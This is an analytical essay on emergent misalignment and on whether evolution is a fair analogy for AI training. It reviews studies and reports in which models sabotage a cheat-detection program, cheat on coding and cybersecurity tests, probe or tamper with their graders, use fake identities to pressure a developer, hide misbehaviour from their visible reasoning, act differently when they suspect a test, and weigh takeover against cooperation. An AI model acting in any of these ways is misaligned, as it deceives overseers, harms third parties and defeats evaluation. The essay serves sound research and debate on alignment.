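In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained as a helpful assistant, and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked it about other things, such as how to make a quick buck. On eight selected questions, the original model never gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers, but the fine-tuned model did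 about 20 percent of the time. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Two controls help to explain it. Models trained on secure code did not change, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The assistant's replies were identical in the two insecure sets, so learning to write insecure code can't have been enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that secretly giving insecure code to a trusting user implies malice, while giving it to a teacher who wants it does not.

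Praising Nazis was not a means to anything in this experiment, since it did not help the model write insecure code. A new hostile goal would explain the praise better, but behavior that comes from such a goal should not depend much on how a question is worded. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned behavior can depend almost completely on wording. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model answered ordinary questions normally. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when it was a road trip.

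The same thing happened when they mixed helpful conversations into the insecure code, or trained on such conversations afterwards. In the first three rows below, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was a note that the answer was for a class.

| Model | Training | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
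| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies one of the original controls, though GPT-4o hardly showed the effect there. Habits are typically sensitive to cues, but a model acting from habit would have repeated what it practised. A fish habit would lead a model to poison fish recipes, but it wouldn't explain why this model gave bad advice about making money in the maritime industry 4.3 percent of the time.

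### Cheating on coding tests

Betley's team chose the bad examples and put them into the training set. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary development, in which the model learned the bad behaviour because reinforcement learning rewarded it. They first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending a program early so that the checker records a pass. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training where these tricks worked.

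At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to the cheating. It complied with requests from malicious users and reasoned about how to hide its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the program about 12 percent of the time. Sabotaging the detector could lead to more reward by protecting a cheat, but helping a stranger with a crime would not, and the training had never rewarded such help.

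When the training instructions framed cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result, in which documents broke the association between exploiting tests and being a bad character, and the wider misconduct disappeared. The reward was the same with and without the new framing, so an observer could not have predicted from the reward alone which model would turn to sabotage, but would have had a good chance after also reading the instructions and knowing what people think of cheats.

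Developers call this method inoculation prompting, and Dubiński and colleagues found that its protection can be incomplete. One of their training sets contained 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. Models trained on it without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the format of those answers. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the new models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when that instruction was present and almost never did otherwise. In some of them, even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the claim.

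### A change of role

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for most of these results. To predict text, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds speak and act. Post-training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes. Training the model on a reply makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that reply. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's code is probably malicious, so a model trained to do this may also behave badly in other ways.

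An example with invented numbers shows why the user's request matters. Suppose the model starts with a 98 percent chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 2 percent chance that it is malicious. A conscientious programmer leaves an unmentioned flaw in 1 percent of jobs and a malicious one in 50 percent. One flawed job then raises the chance of malice to about 50 percent, and a second raises it to 98 percent. If the user had asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer would have supplied it, and the chance would have stayed at 2 percent. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning purely as this kind of updating is somewhat too simple, but it gives the right idea. They compare inoculation to a school play, where a child praised for playing the bully learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

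Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. Misconduct increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such patterns form very early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model, though it tested only four characters in two families of models.

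The explanation also accounts for odd behavior that no developer would have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began another Claude model's reply with words about its secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, the standard goal of runaway machines in writing about AI. Neither answer is good evidence of a goal, because both resemble what people write about shop staff and about machines with secret plans.

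If this is right, the nearest human parallel to emergent misalignment is a change of role. A quiet man who joins a gang may soon be swearing, lying and sneering at the police without being taught each of these things, because he already knew how gang members behave. The chef's devotion instead grew over twenty years of work, with no existing character for her to adopt. Emergent misalignment is therefore poor evidence for premise 2, that higher goals grow out of drives. The malicious character's aims did come from people with drives and a culture, but they developed in those people, not in the model. Emergent misalignment also fits the claim that language models have no drives of their own.

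A role can still do harm while it lasts. A model playing the malicious character could act on that character's aims if it had access to a company's computers. A role can also be incoherent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant may end up valuing things that nobody intended.

This explanation may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on bad examples also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, and that some of the bad behaviour comes from this damage rather than from a villainous character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that character selection does not predict how coherent the new character will be. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an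 assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they expect long reinforcement learning to make aims that belong to no character more likely.

### Preferences in paired choices

A character with settled values should make consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They had each model choose between two outcomes at a time. They asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

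They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ turns a distance into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot averages 1, the property rights average 0 and both variances are one half, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time. If the parrot's average rises to 2, it should do so 98 percent of the time. The better one set of utilities fits all the choices, the more the model resembles something with a single scale of values.

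The fit improved steadily as models grew. So did transitivity, which means that a model preferring a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to an umbrella also prefers the parrot to the umbrella. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1 percent of the time. These preferences also had some influence outside the multiple-choice format. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

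Some of the values were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, which recalls Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist change.

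Nobody at OpenAI wrote an exchange rate for lives, so these values go beyond the developers' instructions. But the utilities of larger models resembled one another, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If so, the preferences come at least partly from human writing, and a forecaster would do better to study that writing than any one company's instructions. However, companies also use similar post-training methods, which could explain some of the resemblance.

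Other researchers doubt that the choices reveal stable values. *Style over Story* (2025) cites work in which trivial changes to a prompt altered a model's answers about its own personality. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose whichever option came first, while GPT-4o showed little sign of this. This habit can't explain the results in *Utility Engineering*, because reversing the order makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent, and the large models there had strong preferences.

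The effects of wording are harder to cancel out than the effects of order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that judgements change with the phrasing of a question and the method of asking it, and proposes that one model's choices combine several different rankings. This would fit a system that can play many characters, since the phrasing of a question might affect which character answers.

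A model's ranking may also be consistent but have little effect on its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, but in behavioural experiments the preferences failed to work as incentives. The chef's devotion makes her miss dinners and a good deal of sleep, whereas a model gives up nothing when it chooses between A and B. If a person always ranked opera above football but never bought an opera ticket, we would probably call the ranking an opinion rather than a goal.

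One experiment by Marks and colleagues is some evidence against the view that only the Assistant has preferences. They wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. If it lands heads, Claude Sonnet 4.5 will solve a dice problem, which it likes, and if it lands tails, it will plan to poison a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model finish it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the pretrained model typically gave each side about an even chance, so post-training had created a preference that affected even the text the model wrote for the user. This is better evidence of something like a goal than a ranking alone, though the model only had to choose a word.

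### Flattery as a trained drive

If any tendency of current language models corresponds to hunger, flattery is a good candidate, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggested. The reward used in training is a plausible source. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model was praising almost anything users told it. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

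But people flatter each other in writing too. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large models tended to repeat users' political opinions back to them even before any training on human ratings. So reward may have strengthened something the models had learned by imitation, as in the invented example of the business plan. Anthropic has identified patterns of activity inside models that control traits such as flattery, but Marks and colleagues report that either training or an instruction alone can strengthen patterns like these, so looking inside a model doesn't settle where its flattery came from.

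Hunger persists even when it is no help, and a better test would look for the same persistence in a model. Suppose a user explains that praise is useless to her and that any more of it will make her stop using the product. A model that flatters to please her should stop. A model that believes her and still calls her question brilliant has something more like an urge. Such an urge need not belong to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues imagine a model whose developers rewarded it for keeping users engaged, and which learned to switch to whatever character held each user's attention. None of the characters would have engagement as a goal, but the whole system would behave as if it had a drive towards it. The researchers expect that such a drive would be easy to predict from the training.

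### Agents and their graders

Models that work as agents also tend to get a task marked as finished by whatever route is open, which might be another trained drive. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated. They looked up answers online, got round network restrictions and probed the software evaluating them. When a design mistake made one test impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. More capable models did not cheat more, so AISI thinks the behaviour depends mainly on how developers trained them.

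In a 2026 investigation summarised by Brennan and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

Most of this looks like new means, since training rewarded passing the test and cheating is a way to pass. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that pursues what its grader rewards instead of what the designers intended, and compares it with the agent that ran past the coin. But a model is usually no longer learning when it is evaluated, so a high score doesn't change its weights. If it still pursues a high score, it is acting on something it acquired from earlier rewards, as a well-fed rat does when it presses the lever.

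A more serious case came to light in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the bounds of an AISI security test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake identities to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

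The model was pursuing the goal the testers had set and had not replaced it with one of its own, but the restraint that should have gone with that goal failed. This is a problem for anyone relying on the restraint, but as an example of the argument from instincts, the case is closer to Midas than to the monk.

### Training a tendency away

People have never managed to breed or educate hunger out of themselves, and those who take a vow of celibacy still feel sexual desire. Developers can retrain a model, and there is some evidence that this works on particular faults. When Dubiński and colleagues gave their insecure-code models further training on helpful conversations, misaligned answers to ordinary questions became rarer as the number of conversations grew, and almost disappeared after 10,000. Training on a different set of harmless examples had similar results.

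Such results count against the idea that a trained tendency is as fixed as an instinct. They are less informative about what has changed inside the model, because retraining might remove a tendency or might teach the model where not to show it. The retrained GPT-4o still gave a few misaligned answers when the researchers asked it to reply in Python. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made their cheating model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks. Brennan and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it.

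XenoSpectrum reports a disagreement of this sort over the newer Claude models. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether its successors behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

### Models that suspect a test

Suspicion of this kind is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 as more aware of their situation than its other recent models.

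A model may suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. cheema discusses how Anthropic tried to measure how often suspicion affects what a model does. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during audits and judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a definite choice. They found that it had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about the effect's direction or size. It would be alarming if a model behaved well in 43 percent of audits only because it suspected a test, but not if it just became a little more formal.

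OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what their testers wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so suspicion of being tested may not always improve behaviour. The conduct of Mythos 5 suggests one reason, which is that a model may see less harm in attacking people it takes for simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was unreal. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models even if they misstate how often each one misbehaves.

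Another approach is to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary work. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method that takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. When the researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised standard safety tests at least 98.9 percent of the time. The researchers used about 1.3 million real conversations to forecast whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in the next model. Where the rate changed significantly, the forecasts were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for forecasts based on standard tests, which is close to chance. But the method tests one reply at a time, so it is better suited to a chatbot than to an agent that works on a job for days and may cause harm well into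 it.

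## Whether the analogy supports alarm or reassurance

If training does leave a machine with lasting aims its designers never specified, how much this matters depends on what the aims are. Both pessimists and optimists have used human history to guess. Pessimists note that natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, yet humans now use contraception and take vows of celibacy. Optimists point to science, art and the campaign against slavery.

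### Mink and its conversation partners

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the path from training to a machine's aims is complicated, so the aims will probably be strange, and that hardly any strange aim is best served by keeping people alive and well. Their book illustrates this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users talking. Scott Alexander retells the story in his review for Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat all day and express delight. With a small complication, Mink prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and talks to machines it has designed for the purpose. With a larger one, strings of nonsense excite it more than any conversation, much as opioids affect people more strongly than ordinary pleasures. Mink acts this way without hating anyone, because it has better ways than human company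 to get what it wants.

The machine-learning researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expected a better outcome from an AI whose only goal was to find simple explanations for what it observed. He thought it would value humans for their science and art, because science looks for simple explanations and people often find simplicity beautiful. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI could achieve its goal far better without humans. It could build devices that turn a short number into a long, complicated signal and then reveal the number. Each device would provide a puzzling observation with a simple explanation, far faster than any scientist could.

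That is a good answer to Schmidhuber, but his machine has only one aim, which it pursues without limit. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real machines to have a messy mix of aims, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has used this against them. He estimates that kindness makes up at least a millionth of what people care about. Even a trillionth might lead a very powerful machine to spare humanity, because doing so would use so few of its resources. The messier a machine's aims are, the more likely they are to include a little kindness. Christiano therefore finds it odd to be confident that machines will have a million times less kindness than humans, the only intelligent minds we have met.

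A machine with a little kindness could also direct it at the wrong thing. Dogs love their owners, but superintelligent dogs might replace them with ideal owners who never tire of throwing sticks. Christiano's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that machines would be indifferent to people, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be good.

### Friends and people who look like friends

Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness is weak evidence about machines because natural selection had to work through a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or some 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, argues that this is too little room for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors had to look like good friends before they were clever enough to fake it safely, and genes that made them real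 friends were a simple solution. Gradient descent trains a network by directly adjusting its weights, which can number in the billions. It can store separate patterns for an enormous range of conversations, so it has less need of the shortcut of real friendship. Just as a model can predict a drunk person's speech without getting drunk, it can learn to write what a loyal friend would say without becoming one.

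*Niceness is unnatural* makes the related argument that kindness served a purpose for our ancestors that other arrangements could also have served. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, also from the supplement, adds that a machine that started out kind might stop being kind as it changed itself.

These arguments are reasons not to count on kindness appearing by itself, but they are weaker when developers train for it. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a language model is more likely to end up caring about honesty and harmlessness because it learns what those words mean before developers shape its motives.

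Carlsmith also thinks that most of the bad behaviour so far has served recognisable human goals, such as finishing the task. The experiments with insecure code fit this, since those models came to act like familiar villains. He complains that pessimists count every strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. Both should count, though a chatbot's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how a machine would act if it could get away with behaving badly.

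### Who decides that a goal is higher

Nearly everything people are proud of lies beyond the second gap. Optimists argue that if hunger and fear could lead to geometry and the abolition of slavery, machines that outgrow their instructions may also move on to something better. A more modest version of the argument is that natural selection, for whatever reason, produced a way of learning that turns most children into fairly kind adults, and engineers might study and copy it.

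The optimist's list leaves out the holy wars, human sacrifice and learned defences of slavery that the same drives also led people to. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the point by comparing natural selection to an engineer. If it had been trying to produce a particular set of values, the wide differences between people would be a bad sign, because an engineer wants the same result each time.

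A deeper problem with the word "higher" is that people who call concern for strangers a higher goal than hunger are judging by values that came from the same process as that concern. It is therefore unsurprising that they approve of it. Suppose a machine trained to sort invoices developed the overriding goal of keeping its ledgers symmetrical, and left bills unpaid to do so. This would be a higher goal than sorting invoices by the machine's own standard, but its owners would consider it a malfunction.

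In the analogy, designers take the place of natural selection, whose criterion is reproductive success. By that criterion, proving a theorem is worth about nothing and taking a vow of celibacy is very bad. The achievements that reassure optimists are achievements only by human standards. Human history therefore gives designers no reason to expect that goals which grow beyond their instructions will be good by the designers' standard.

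The same point limits the case for alarm, because a departure from the selection criterion need not harm anyone. A celibate monk, for example, departs from it about as far as anybody can without hurting others. How people have treated less powerful creatures is a more useful guide to whether strange goals are dangerous to others. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* mentions that Stuart Russell calls this worry the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. People do care about gorillas, but that concern has not been enough to keep them safe.

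An optimist could reply that some goals really are higher, and that any sufficiently clever mind would discover this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the opposing view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Evolutionary debunking arguments also give philosophers reason to doubt that human moral beliefs track such truths. If those beliefs spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, people might hold them whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that such arguments create problems even for stating what alignment should achieve. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which, roughly, several moral views influence decisions and none settles them alone. If they are right, designers can't treat their own idea of "higher" as a fixed target either.

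### Foxes, beetles and breeders

Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better model of AI training than natural selection, because a breeder, unlike natural selection, looks at each litter, decides which animals to keep and changes the plan if it is going badly. He imagined breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them. He thought such people would probably stay friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. He also thought that if the friendliest and cleverest of them ran the programme carefully, it might keep working until their descendants were far more capable than anyone alive today.

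The best-known experiment of this kind began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters scored how each young fox responded when they offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. They usually let no more than 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, so that any change would come from the genes. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, reported the results in American Scientist in 1999. By the tenth generation, 18 percent of the pups belonged to an "elite" that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. That share rose to 35 percent by the twentieth generation, and to 70 to 80 percent after forty years and about 45,000 foxes.

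Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, which many biologists took to be side effects of selecting for tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in 2020. They traced the foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century, and found old photographs of farm foxes with white patches. The experiment had not started with wild animals, so it can't show that selection for tameness created those features. The foxes were also already tamer than wild ones when the experiment began. But the steady rise in friendliness over so many generations is good evidence that people can produce a social drive by selecting for it.

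Breeding for one measured result can also go badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares describe experiments from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and colleagues selected for groups of beetles whose numbers grew slowly. Some beetles laid eggs less successfully, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that especially liked larvae, but none learned to eat less. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a lesson about natural selection, but it is also a lesson about breeders, because Wade's team arranged the selection. The team got the low numbers it had selected for, by means that nobody would have chosen. Similarly, breeders of pugs and bulldogs got flat faces along with trouble breathing.

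Those failures were at least easy to see. Defenders of the book also mention the tiger, whose orange coat stands out to people but is hard for deer to tell from green leaves. Tigers evolved to be hard for deer to see, so their colour could vary in ways deer couldn't notice. Developers likewise select only on what they can observe, so a model may differ from what they hoped for in ways they can't observe.

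Critics reply that this makes training sound too random. Gradient descent tends to find simple networks among all those that would fit the training data, so most of the bizarre possibilities are unlikely. They are right about this, but the simplest goal that fits the data may not be the intended one. In CoinRun, "go right" fitted the training levels as well as "get the coin" and was arguably simpler.

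Training also gives developers more control than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each batch of examples. But Belyaev's foxes could not recognise a test, so they could not have acted tame only while being scored. Recent language models often detect that a situation may be a test, and so could behave well only when tested.

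Another difference concerns the second gap. Belyaev changed how foxes feel towards people, but Christiano's imaginary people, unlike foxes, would found religions and argue about what their feelings commit them to. Breeding could give them a warm disposition without determining what they would come to believe it required of them.

### Domestic machines and feral ones

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that competition between companies and armies will favour selfish, deceptive machines. Boudry and Friederich reply by comparing AI to domesticated animals. They accept that AI systems vary, descend from earlier versions and succeed or fail in the market, which is enough for natural selection in a broad sense. But dogs meet the same conditions, and most are friendly because breeders did not let the vicious ones reproduce.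 Boudry and Friederich define an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats, most of which choose their own mates, are only partly domesticated. By this definition AI remains domesticated, because people still decide which systems to develop and release.

Hendrycks expects that control to weaken as companies hand more decisions to machines to keep up with rivals. Boudry and Friederich answer that ruthless competition between firms doesn't have to produce ruthless products. They give the example of airlines, which compete fiercely but have become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous ones.

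The comparison with airlines works only for faults that customers can see. A crash is public, whereas an assistant that quietly flatters its users or fools its grader may look like the better product. AISI found cheating in its cybersecurity tests that no customer had asked for. Boudry also admits that domestication has been shallow in animals. Dogs still bite, and after thousands of years of breeding, cattle and pigs still fight for their lives at the slaughterhouse. He agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent machines could well become dangerous if they competed to survive and copy themselves without people choosing among them.

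### MacAskill's review and two replies

The philosopher William MacAskill made several of these objections in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought evolution was a good way to explain the basics of AI training to general readers, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He argued that developers will be trying to make systems that pursue the intended goals in new environments, whereas evolution had no such aim. Developers can watch a system in many settings, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape one mind in detail instead of choosing among random variants, and they can partly inspect its inner workings. They can also train against a desire for power, which natural selection often favored.

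The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that the review had left out the middle of the book's argument. On his reading, the book uses evolution only to support the claim that the link between training and the resulting aims is complicated and poorly understood. It then adds that developers will find some of the complications hard to spot and fix, and that some will appear only after a machine has thought for a long time, corrected itself or built other machines. The book's strong conclusion depends on all these claims, and MacAskill's list of differences mostly doesn't address the later ones.

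Gillen took "training" in the book to mean running the algorithm on a set of data, with nobody examining the results and making changes. One critic answered that few readers would understand the word so narrowly, and that if the book did mean this, it should have explained what happens when developers examine the results, as they do in practice.

Gillen seems right about the structure of the argument, but on his reading evolution plays only a small part in it. He also notes that the chapter gives only brief examples of complications that are hard to spot, and doesn't defend the claim that they are hard to fix. The comparison with breeding casts doubt on that claim. His late complications are close to what the second gap would look like in a machine.

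Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to supply the missing defence. Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, restates the argument without appealing to evolution. Bensinger argues that training a model to succeed tends to produce many conflicting inner drives that happen to balance out into success. Current models, on this account, show signs of the problem, and developers respond with patches that leave its causes in place. For example, developers may work hard to keep a model within its rules, but the model then breaks them when a user switches to Portuguese.

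The experiments with language models give each side some support. Retraining the insecure-code models worked much like one of Bensinger's patches, since some of the misconduct came back when a question contained the right cue. Reframing cheating as acceptable worked better, and researchers thought of it because they had a theory of what caused the misconduct.

### How much evidence one species provides

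Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, has asked whether the human case adds anything to the general argument that training fixes how a system behaves in the situations it meets during training but leaves open what it will do elsewhere. He noticed that human indifference to genes is an odd warning, because the analogy would be more alarming if people cared only about preserving their genes. It would then suggest that a trained machine might care only about preserving its own weights and so resist any attempt to retrain it.

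Garfinkel suggested looking at how particular human motives have carried over to new conditions. People who killed at random were often killed or driven out, and most people now find it very hard to kill. The aversion is far from perfect. On high estimates, our ancestors killed an average of about 0.25 people each. Some people today hardly feel the aversion at all, and it is weaker for killing with a drone strike than with a rock. Garfinkel gave it about a B-minus as a precedent for training machines not to kill.

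One reply to Garfinkel was that the human case is hardly evidence of anything once someone accepts the general argument. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* applies a useful test. If evolution and machine learning work alike, the analogy should help predict ordinary facts about machine learning. Someone suggested that both processes get stuck unless they sometimes take bigger steps. The answer was that this seems to be false if it means that a step size that goes up and down should beat one that only shrinks.

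An illustration with invented numbers shows how little one case can move a belief when the likeness is in doubt. Let H be the claim that machines trained by present methods will have aims that seriously conflict with their designers' intentions, and suppose someone gives H a 20 percent chance. The evidence, E, is that natural selection produced people who don't aim at reproduction. If evolution and training correspond closely, E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. If they don't correspond, E has nothing to do with H, and its probability is 0.6 in both cases. Where *c* is the chance that they correspond,

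P(E | H) = 0.9*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*)

P(E | not H) = 0.3*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*)

Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds on H, 1 to 4, by the ratio of these two numbers.

| Chance of close correspondence | Ratio | Chance of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.67 | 29% |
| 20% | 1.22 | 23% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 22% |

Someone who already accepted the general argument would have expected E even if H were false, so for them the 0.3 becomes 0.8. With a 20 percent chance of correspondence, their belief in H then rises only from 20 percent to about 20.5 percent.

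The calculation leaves the original 20 percent unchanged, so it should not reassure anyone who was already worried. The same reasoning applies to the hopeful evidence, because the growth of moral concern happened in the same single species and the doubts about correspondence weaken it just as much. A single case is strong evidence only against a universal claim. The human case shows that intense selection for a result does not always produce creatures that want that result, however different brains and computers are.

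### What developers should do

In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms, who sides with the pessimists, agrees with MacAskill that the comparison with evolution has limited value. Harms thinks careful training could make a system fairly robust in new conditions, but doubts that companies will be careful enough. At a minimum, Harms says, developers should choose a simple, well-understood goal, perhaps accepting correction, that would not cause a disaster if the machine pursued it with far more power than expected. They should train the system in many environments, including hostile ones, on the assumption that it has learned a proxy. Then they should test it in strange new environments where they can check the right answer, and start from scratch if it fails. Harms predicts that the company that first builds human-level AI won't make this a priority.

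Carlsmith would also have developers aim for machines that follow instructions and refuse any chance to seize power, deceive people or resist being switched off. A machine meant to run the world for ever would need almost exactly the right values, because extreme pursuit of slightly wrong ones could leave nothing worth having. The machines he prefers could have quite strange motives, provided they refused in every dangerous situation they actually met. Image classifiers are a modest precedent, since they make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses. Even so, Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, calls it extremely dangerous to rely on machines that are cleverer than people and have strange motives, and would want to move past that situation quickly.

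Boudry wants developers to remove any trace of self-preservation from AI systems. He compares the ideal system to a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten. He and Friederich also want people to keep control over which systems get copied.

MacAskill has suggested making machines with dangerous aims safer by making them averse to risk. Suppose a machine wants only paperclips, but a modest salary would give it nearly all the satisfaction it could get. If it sees a 90 percent chance that people will pay it and a 70 percent chance that a takeover would succeed, it will take the salary. But Harms objects that trusting people may be the riskier choice, because they could replace the machine later. The scheme fails once the machine thinks a takeover is less risky, so it suits moderately capable machines better than very powerful ones.

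Both sides want developers to inspect a machine's aims during training, but they disagree about how much to rely on the results. Bensinger compares a developer to a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day and feels safe because the army grows so slowly. Tests on a general who can't yet stage a coup are weak evidence of what he will do when he can. If the ruler could read the general's mind and trained him to stop wondering whether a coup would succeed, the training would still have to work once he was strong enough to succeed. Fox breeders never faced this problem because their foxes never became more powerful than they were.

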